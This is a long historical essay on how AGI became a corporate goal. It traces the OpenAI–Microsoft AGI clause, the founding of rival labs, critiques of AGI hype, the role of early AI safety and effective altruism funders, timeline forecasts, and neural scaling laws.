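In the 2018 term sheet for its for-profit arm, OpenAI advised investors to think of an investment as a kind of donation, since nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI. It also limited their returns. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the deal's terms, whose history Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep any one investor from controlling AGI. But Altman needed Microsoft's money. He told Musk in 2020 that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to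 DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth that much. It didn't specify how many kinds of work counted as "most" or who should measure this. OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI early, because that would free it from Microsoft, and Microsoft had a reason to deny that AGI had arrived.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than ability. A company could in principle make $100 billion by selling advertisements in a popular chatbot that was worse than people at most jobs, or build a machine better than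 people at nearly every job and never reach $100 billion because competitors had driven prices down.

The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier terms had prohibited.

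In April 2026, before the panel had ruled on AGI, the companies replaced these conditions with dates. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps making capped revenue payments until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge's reporters both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

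For nearly seven years, two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried to define when the AGI threshold would be crossed. They moved from a general description to a profit target, then to a panel, and finally to calendar dates. Ordinary commercial reasons could explain the last change, since investors dislike uncertainty. But the episode suggests that AGI is much easier to use as a mission than as a legal condition.

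### New companies to stop a single winner

Musk kept trying to compete with Google after he left OpenAI's board. In February 2018, his aide Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, because she thought a good future probably required it. Musk doubted he could. That November, he told the video-game executive Gabe Newell that he would use Tesla's money instead, which gave him at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". In 2023 he launched xAI, a direct competitor to OpenAI, and in February 2025 he asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property.

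OpenAI's own staff founded other rivals. Dario Amodei, who had led its research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to build advanced AI with more emphasis on safety than they thought OpenAI would give it. Anthropic has since argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Altman had made much the same argument about Google to Musk in May 2015. Anthropic's public justification doesn't prove that its founders left because they feared OpenAI would win, and the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit are little help on that question because they concern OpenAI's history.

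Sutskever went further in 2024, when he left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company named after what is supposed to follow AGI. Its founders announced that a safe superintelligence would be their first and only product, so that they would not have to rush other products to market.

Metz and colleagues sum up this history by saying that the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it, and that their distrust of one another then fed the competition. The pattern is clearest for OpenAI, where the founders' messages document it. It also had a benefit by the founders' own standards, because they wanted to prevent Google from having AGI to itself, and Google now has several strong competitors. But they had also wanted to avoid a race, and each new company gave the others another reason to hurry.

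### Belief or sales pitch?

Some critics think money better explains why companies talk about AGI. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies constantly present AGI as imminent because the promise attracts investment. It also says that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has dismissed worries about data centres' energy use on the grounds that advanced AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The belief that some company will build AGI whatever happens also gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing systems.

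AI Now extends this criticism to warnings about extinction. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it extremely powerful, and anyone who believes the warning may want their own country to get the product first. AI Now compares the present boom with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its goals.

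*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why the promise of AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype about a technology usually fades within a few years, when people can see what it does. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check it in the present. AGI is also less narrowly defined than a technology such as insulin, which either works or doesn't, so each investor or official can imagine a different benefit, and a company that misses one goal can point to another. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and need a few enormous successes, so a company said to be worth the whole future economy is attractive to them even if its chance of success is small.

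Investors in Safe Superintelligence, for example, were paying for the expectation of a superintelligence. The company's founders had announced that they would sell nothing until they had built one. Less than a year later, by March 2025, the company was already worth $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal headline that AI Now cites.

But this explanation fits the spread of the belief better than its origin. Legg was trying to define and measure general intelligence in 2007, when many researchers thought the subject would harm their reputations. DeepMind's first major investment was about $2.25 million, and Hassabis spent a year preparing to ask for it. Altman told Musk in private that nobody could stop AI before OpenAI had a name or a product. AI Now's own chronology is consistent with this, since it describes companies like OpenAI first using "AGI" as shorthand for a goal and only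 later making it central to their marketing.

Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI's champions as people who reject democratic regulation. Altman's first email doesn't fit this description well, because in it he promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. But such a promise is easy to make before any regulation exists.

Some of OpenAI's early staff gave up a lot of money to join. The founding team's salaries started at $175,000 and rose to $275,000 the day after the launch, and the team also got a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. Wojciech Zaremba, a member of that team, had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. People who cared only about money could have earned more, with less risk, at the companies OpenAI was trying to beat.

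Belief in AGI was always partly tied to money. Goertzel hoped that the name AGI would bring in funding. Years later, Musk wrote that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent. OpenAI could not afford to outbid Google for people, but its grand mission helped recruit them, and their presence made the mission more believable to investors.

### What the emails can and cannot settle

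The messages show that fear of Google and DeepMind was part of the plan from the first email, and that Altman's private reasons in 2015 were broadly the same as OpenAI's later public reasons. They also show that the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017 because they thought AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. O'Brien (2026) notes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman still agreed at the trial that building AI required enormous amounts of money.

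The documents are weaker evidence about sincerity, because most of them were written to persuade somebody. Altman wanted Musk's money and reputation, and he knew what Musk was afraid of. A PC Gamer journalist who read the documents concluded that Musk had been sincere about the nonprofit mission, at least at the time, and that Altman had emphasized it. Altman's words could reflect real conviction, an effort to appeal to Musk, or quite possibly both.

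Brockman's private notes are more revealing, since he wasn't writing to impress anyone. In September 2017 he wrote that the negotiations were the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim of fraud. Also in September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected sooner to Musk's control. By 2017, then, the wish to get rich was one motive, but the two men also feared dictatorship enough to risk the deal.

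The documents are also selective and incomplete. Lawyers chose the trial exhibits to win a case, and OpenAI published its own selection of emails to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. Some passages are blacked out, and the founders settled many things by telephone or in person.

The trial did not resolve the dispute about motive either. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. In May 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

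The documents also don't show whether Hassabis was as dangerous as OpenAI's founders thought, because almost nothing in them comes from DeepMind's side. The founders wrote about him constantly, and in 2018 Zilis passed on a rumour that some of his colleagues met in a London coffee shop without their phones to avoid being spied on. In the one substantial message from Hassabis, he warns Musk that OpenAI's approach could make AI more dangerous.

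## What did early AI safety and effective altruism contribute?

DeepMind's founders reached their first big investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, and both Musk and Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to a small community that had been writing about superintelligence since about 2000, when no company was close to building it. Its members later supplied AI companies with ideas, money and staff. Many of them also warned against a race, and people still disagree about whether the community did more to start or restrain it.

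### From building AI to fearing it

Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A 2001 announcement in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described a plan to design and teach an AI that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". The Institute also began developing its own programming language for the project.

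The organisation that later became famous for its warnings began by trying to build AGI first. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the kind of design a benevolent machine would need, but he did not yet take failure seriously. He explained his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In late 2002 he concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, so far as the plan made sense at all. He decided to stop trying to build such a machine until he knew how to make it safe.

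Yudkowsky's essay also shows that the argument for racing is old. AGI researchers used to tell him that if they paused to work on safety, a project that didn't care about safety would beat them. He admitted that he "used to say things like that", but had since realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful project could still be too careless.

Shane Legg disagreed in the comments, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He expected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who did the safety work first would probably not be first to AGI. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching AGI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good.

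The Institute changed course more slowly than its founder. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Peter Thiel, who had started matching other people's donations in late 2005, remained an important funder until 2015. In 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to the mathematics of safe AI. Timelines records that even then its mission allowed it to build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary".

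Two other institutions spread its concerns. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for essays and debate about clear thinking, in February 2009, partly because he had found that people could not follow his arguments about AI without some grounding in probability and bias. The Institute soon described the site as a key place to find recruits. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and ran until it closed in 2024, gave academic standing to questions previously discussed on mailing lists. Dai (2010) noticed in *everything-list and the Singularity* that these circles overlapped. Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, which the physicist Max Tegmark had just joined.

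### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010, and that October he attacked the Institute's central belief. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, was writing as a friendly critic, since he was still one of its advisers. He reconstructed the belief as an argument in three steps:

1. An advanced AGI that nobody has proved to be friendly will probably improve itself very suddenly.
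2. Its mind will then probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit human values, because those values are complex and fragile.
3. Such a machine would not keep people happy, or even keep them around.

Goertzel wrote that the "line of argument makes sense, if you accept the premises," but he did not accept them. The second step is easy to doubt, because engineers test early versions and keep what works rather than picking a mind at random from all the possible ones. But testing helps much less if the first step is true, since a system that seemed harmless might be far more capable days later. If takeoff is slow, people can correct the first AGI's faults and it is one more step in a long development, but they get only one attempt if takeoff is sudden.

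The Scary Idea is therefore a version of the threshold view in which nobody should hurry to build AGI, because everything depends on the first one. Someone who agrees that everything depends on the first AGI, but trusts their own team more than its rivals, can easily conclude that their team should hurry.

### Why one event seemed to matter so much

Effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010, tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its early members gave money to prevent malaria. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong in May 2012 why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. Within a few years he was running Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and AI had become one of its priorities. (It has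 called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025.)

Effective altruists often compare causes by expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Human extinction does very well on this test as a thing to prevent, because it would also rule out everyone who might live later. In 2013 Bostrom took 10<sup>16</sup> as a cautious estimate of how many people could still live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then be worth:

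$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8} \text{ lives}$$

That is 100 million lives, far more than any malaria charity could save. For someone who accepts this calculation, a slight chance that the work will help is enough to justify it, even if they don't believe that AI will probably kill everyone.

But the same multiplication applies to mistakes. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2. The grant will probably help, but its expected effect is to raise the risk by 0.02 points (0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1). Nobody could measure figures like these for a real grant to an AI laboratory, so the method depended heavily on the judgement of the people who used it.

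Expected-value reasoning also favoured focusing on scenarios in which AGI came soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years, and that work done today would count twenty times as much in that case because few other people would have had time to help. The early scenario then contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected value, and the later ones contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The early scenario accounts for more than two-thirds of the total even though it is unlikely. A foundation could therefore organise much of its work around imminent AGI while thinking it improbable, and an outsider who looked only at its spending might wrongly conclude that it was confident AGI would come soon.

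Some effective altruists doubted that the decisive moment was close. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued in 2019 that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most influential time in history were now, and that it might be wiser to save resources for later.

### A word that avoided the human level

Open Philanthropy usually wrote about "transformative AI" instead of AGI. In 2016, Karnofsky defined it as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by its effects partly so that AI could count as transformative even if it lacked many human abilities. This definition doesn't require anyone to decide when a machine has become general, as the first of the five claims in the threshold view does.

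The change of vocabulary weakened the other claims less. The industrial revolution took decades and had no single inventor, but "transformative AI" sounds like a product, and people soon wanted to know when it would arrive. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, links the date directly to the search for influence by arguing that the sooner such AI might come, the more important it is to think now about making it go well.

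In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the date. Her method has the name "biological anchors" because it uses living things as a guide to how much computation an AI would need. It has four steps:

1. **Estimate the requirement.** Work out how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. One group of anchors assumes a model that does about as much computing as a human brain, trained on tasks that last seconds, hours or much longer. Another anchor adds up the computation in the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history.
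2. **Weight the anchors.** Give each a probability. Cotra kept back 10% in case all of them were much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.
3. **Project the supply.** Estimate how fast spending on AI will rise, how fast computing will get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
4. **Find the year in which supply meets the requirement.**

If the supply grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the last step is a short calculation:

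$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{computation needed} / \text{computation available})}{\log_{10} g}$$

For example, suppose the requirement is a trillion times what was available in 2020. The wait is about 22 years if *g* is 3.6 and about 12 years if *g* is 10.7. Cotra's full model was more complex because she expected growth in spending to slow eventually, and her median date fell in the early 2050s.

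These two values of *g* come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review published in February 2026. The first is roughly what Cotra expected, and the second is what happened. She had predicted spending and chip prices well, but had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about 3 times as efficient. She based her estimate mainly on one paper on image recognition, and acknowledged that this was the part of the model she had studied least. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, its forecast moved to 2030.

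In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked readers not to circulate the charts widely because they did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view. The report became a standard reference anyway. One early reader called it the best thing ever written on the subject and thought everyone should base their forecasts on variations of it. The report also mattered because it came from Open Philanthropy, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, probably supplied most of the money in AI safety.

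The method made the threshold easier to picture, as the point where two lines on a chart cross. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to an earlier date, about 2040, but wrote that she expected AI to take over AI research gradually, without a sudden jump. Her main reason for the earlier date still brought her closer to I. J. Good's view. She had previously assumed that a transformative system would have to do nearly all scientific work, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest.

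Cotra later moved to METR, and her forecasts have continued to prove too slow. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would do practically all AI research by the end of the year. She also guessed that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March she thought 24 hours was much too low (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours.

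In August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked ten of her other predictions and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. It was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but still far from able to organise a wedding. She wrote that an intelligence explosion could begin that year, and she welcomed efforts to make it possible to slow frontier AI down deliberately.

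### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support and a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy applied the reasoning about early scenarios to a grant. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It argued that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy said it was generally willing to invest a lot for a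 small chance of a very large impact.

| Recipient | Grant announced or awarded in 2017 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute | $3,750,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 |

OpenAI thus got eight times as much as MIRI and fifteen times as much as Bostrom's institute. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), a 2016 grant to MIRI had been only $500,000 because of strong reservations about its research. Bostrom's institute received its grant in the same month as OpenAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017).

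The $30 million was a large sum for OpenAI at the time, not much less than the $38 million that Musk gave in total, though Microsoft later invested more than 400 times as much. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its own influence at OpenAI, which it did not think was short of money.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were advising it on technical questions. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure doesn't show that the grant was a favour, and Open Philanthropy consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups before making it. But a foundation whose advisers work for an applicant will find it harder to take seriously the argument that the applicant should not exist.

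It is hard to establish whether the influence was worth the price. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors removed Altman because they did not think he had been candid with them.

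According to O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. Safety advocates had gained formal power over a leading AI company and lost it within a week of using it. Any earlier influence they had on OpenAI's research would be less visible.

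### Taking jobs at AI companies

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, founded in Oxford in 2011, has long recommended AI safety as one of the most valuable fields to enter, and has listed jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It argues that these companies will hire somebody anyway, and that a person who cares about the risks can do safety research on the most advanced models and urge caution from inside.

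This argument is weaker than it looks for jobs that mainly make AI more capable. A cautious applicant who takes such a job does little harm if the next-best applicant would have done the work just as well, but also does little good unless they would behave differently when it matters. If the next-best applicant would have done the work much worse, hiring the cautious one speeds the company up. Safety research jobs partly avoid this problem, though O'Sullivan thinks safety teams also give companies moral cover for moving fast.

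Christiano's own research illustrates how hard it is to separate safety from capability. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements about which of two results was better. He saw it as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, making the product much more useful as well as better behaved. Christiano has acknowledged that the work probably brought commercial AI forward somewhat, but he still thinks it was worth doing.

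Karnofsky has also moved from funding to building. He joined Anthropic, the Amodeis' company, in 2025.

### Members who wanted to slow down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who had run the online reading group on *Superintelligence* and went on to lead the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone had put great effort into making it safe and very little into delaying it. Many of them considered a slowdown impossible. Grace replied that societies had held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. She also denied that countries had to race, arguing that racing is in no one's interest if the winner is likely to die along with the loser.

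Bostrom's definition of existential risk may partly explain the earlier neglect. As *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) points out, the definition includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. By that definition, a world that gave up advanced AI forever might have suffered an existential catastrophe. A delay of a few decades would not count as one, so the definition is no objection to Grace's proposal. But it does help explain why so many people in the field wanted AGI to go well rather than not to happen.

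Public calls for restraint became common soon afterwards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Musk signed, and announced his own AI company four months later.

### Did they start the race they feared?

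The accusation is almost as old as OpenAI. Just after the 2017 grant, Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was relevant to superintelligence. If it was, OpenAI had given DeepMind a close rival and a reason to cut corners, and if not, it was drawing money and talent away from people working on the real problem. Hoffman, who knew many people in the field and had shared a house with Christiano, had not found anyone who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. One reader replied that safety-minded staff had already made OpenAI much less open than its name suggested.

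Altman later made a similar claim, tweeting in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The part about DeepMind's funding is well supported. But Altman may have enjoyed telling this to one of his fiercest critics, and in his first email to Musk he gave a different motive for starting OpenAI, which was fear of Google.

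Other critics object to the community's whole outlook. By 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres were calling it TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions). In a 2024 paper, they traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics through a shared ambition to improve or surpass the human species. They argued that this outlook drives the attempt to build AGI and gives rise to both the people who promise paradise and those who predict extinction. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao likewise describes the two camps as rival factions with the same faith in AGI's power.

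The people and funders did overlap, and Goertzel, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thiel moved in the same circles for years. But an argument's origins don't establish whether it is true, and the label covers people who recommend opposite things. Goertzel wanted to build AGI quickly and in the open, while Yudkowsky wants to prohibit it. Even Grba, who is hostile to the movement, says it is not monolithic. Gebru and Torres also make a more practical criticism that doesn't depend on this history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge or a medical device against a list of what it is supposed to do, but nobody can write such a list for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

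The main reply to the charge of starting the race, made by several readers in comments on Hoffman's post, is that companies would have started it anyway. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader thought OpenAI mattered far less than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and caused a sensation in East Asia. Another noted that South Korea had cited AlphaGo when it increased its spending on AI.

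This is a better defense of the grant to OpenAI than of the community as a whole, because DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, had also raised money with Yudkowsky's help. But Hassabis might have reached Thiel without him, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 suggests that money for this kind of research would not have stayed scarce.

Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between these accounts. Spending records could show whether laboratories with no ties to the community, such as Baidu's, were enlarging their models as fast before OpenAI appeared in 2015 as they did afterwards. If they were, commerce alone could explain most of the race. Internal papers could show why the biggest investors put money in. One email, released by a US court in 2024, suggests ordinary competition. In June 2019, a month before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer told colleagues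 that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. Finally, OpenAI's early budgets and board minutes could show what it would have cut without Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year, and whether Karnofsky ever persuaded it to do something it would not otherwise have done.

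## Why did people come to expect AGI from larger language models?

When DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI, neither expected to get there mainly by predicting text. DeepMind trained agents by reward, which suited Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In 2015 it reported that one design could learn each of 49 Atari games separately from only the screen and the score. OpenAI began similarly. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of games and websites for training such agents, and in 2019 its programs beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

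DeepMind also looked to the brain for ideas. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis and three colleagues noted that the Atari-playing program replayed stored experiences, much as the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, seems to do during rest.

Neither approach gave people a way to estimate when AGI would arrive. An agent that had mastered one game usually had to learn the next from scratch, and nobody knew how many more new ideas AGI would require. Sutskever also thought that new ideas were what was missing, until he emphasized hardware in a 2017 memo.

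### From Baidu to GPT-2

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published some of the earliest systematic evidence that progress in deep learning could be predictable. They trained models on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, they reported that error fell along a power law in all four fields, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. Better model designs lowered the error but did not seem to make it fall faster as the data grew.

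Dario Amodei has said that he first noticed the pattern while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014 and 2015. By his later account, he wrote an internal memo at OpenAI in about 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques mattered much less than a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that a model could keep getting better at. Winning games or predicting text could each serve as that objective, so his argument was not specific to language models.

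OpenAI's own experiments soon made language look promising. In April 2017, Alec Radford, Sutskever and a colleague described a model they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Without being given labels for sentiment, the model had developed a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Radford then led work on GPT-1 (2018), which learned to predict text from books, and GPT-2 (February 2019), which learned from 8 million web pages and was more than ten times as large. GPT-2 could summarise an article, though poorly, if someone typed "TL;DR:" after it, because people on the internet often write a summary after those letters.

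A month later, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that for seventy years researchers had tried to build their own understanding into machines, and that general methods that could use more computing power had eventually worked better. Chess experts had disliked the brute-force search that defeated the world champion in 1997, and specialists in Go, speech and vision were similarly disappointed. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

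People who believe in scaling often cite the essay, but it does not mention language models, and Sutton has since become a critic of them. In a 2025 podcast interview, he said that they depend on enormous amounts of human writing and that systems able to learn from their own experience might overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he had described.

### What the scaling law measures

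A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In a 2025 talk transcribed by CEO Interviews, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, used the example of a speaker at a journal club. The audience expects certain words from such a speaker, and "elephant" is very unlikely to be one of them. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text that it has not seen. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

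While he was working with OpenAI, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, trained many models of different sizes and measured their losses. The largest had about two million times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that if one divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, then:

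$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute used in training, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant fitted to the measurements. Using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89.

| Compute multiplied by | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The returns to scale are poor in one sense, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. But they are very regular, and the shape of the network makes little difference within wide limits. OpenAI scaled up pretraining (training by prediction) by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

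The formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero. No model can predict every word, since writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

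*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The next term is the cost of having too small a model, and the last is the cost of having too little data. DeepMind compared two models that had used about the same compute:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
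| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but beat it on most tests. Kaplan and his colleagues had advised companies with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and his colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in how Hoffmann's team had fitted the formula's constants, but confirmed that model size and data should grow equally. Kaplan's scaling law was regular, but it had led the industry to build models that were too large for their data.

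### From predicting words to general intelligence

Neither formula contains a term for intelligence. The scaling hypothesis is the conjecture that enlarging known kinds of model is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence. It depends on the further assumption that lower loss leads to broader ability.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, persuaded many people that larger language models could lead to AGI. It had a similar design to GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Users could teach it a task by putting examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. If they typed a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, it would usually translate the new word. When given examples of two-digit addition, it answered every problem correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half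 right. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically to translate or add.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion in "The Scaling Hypothesis", published the same month. He described a model that first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. Once it has learned these easy patterns, its remaining mistakes are in passages where a good guess depends on knowing facts, following an argument or keeping track of who did what. The last small reductions in loss are therefore the most valuable. Gwern favoured a strong form of the hypothesis, in which a good general design only has to get bigger, over a weak form, in which researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one.

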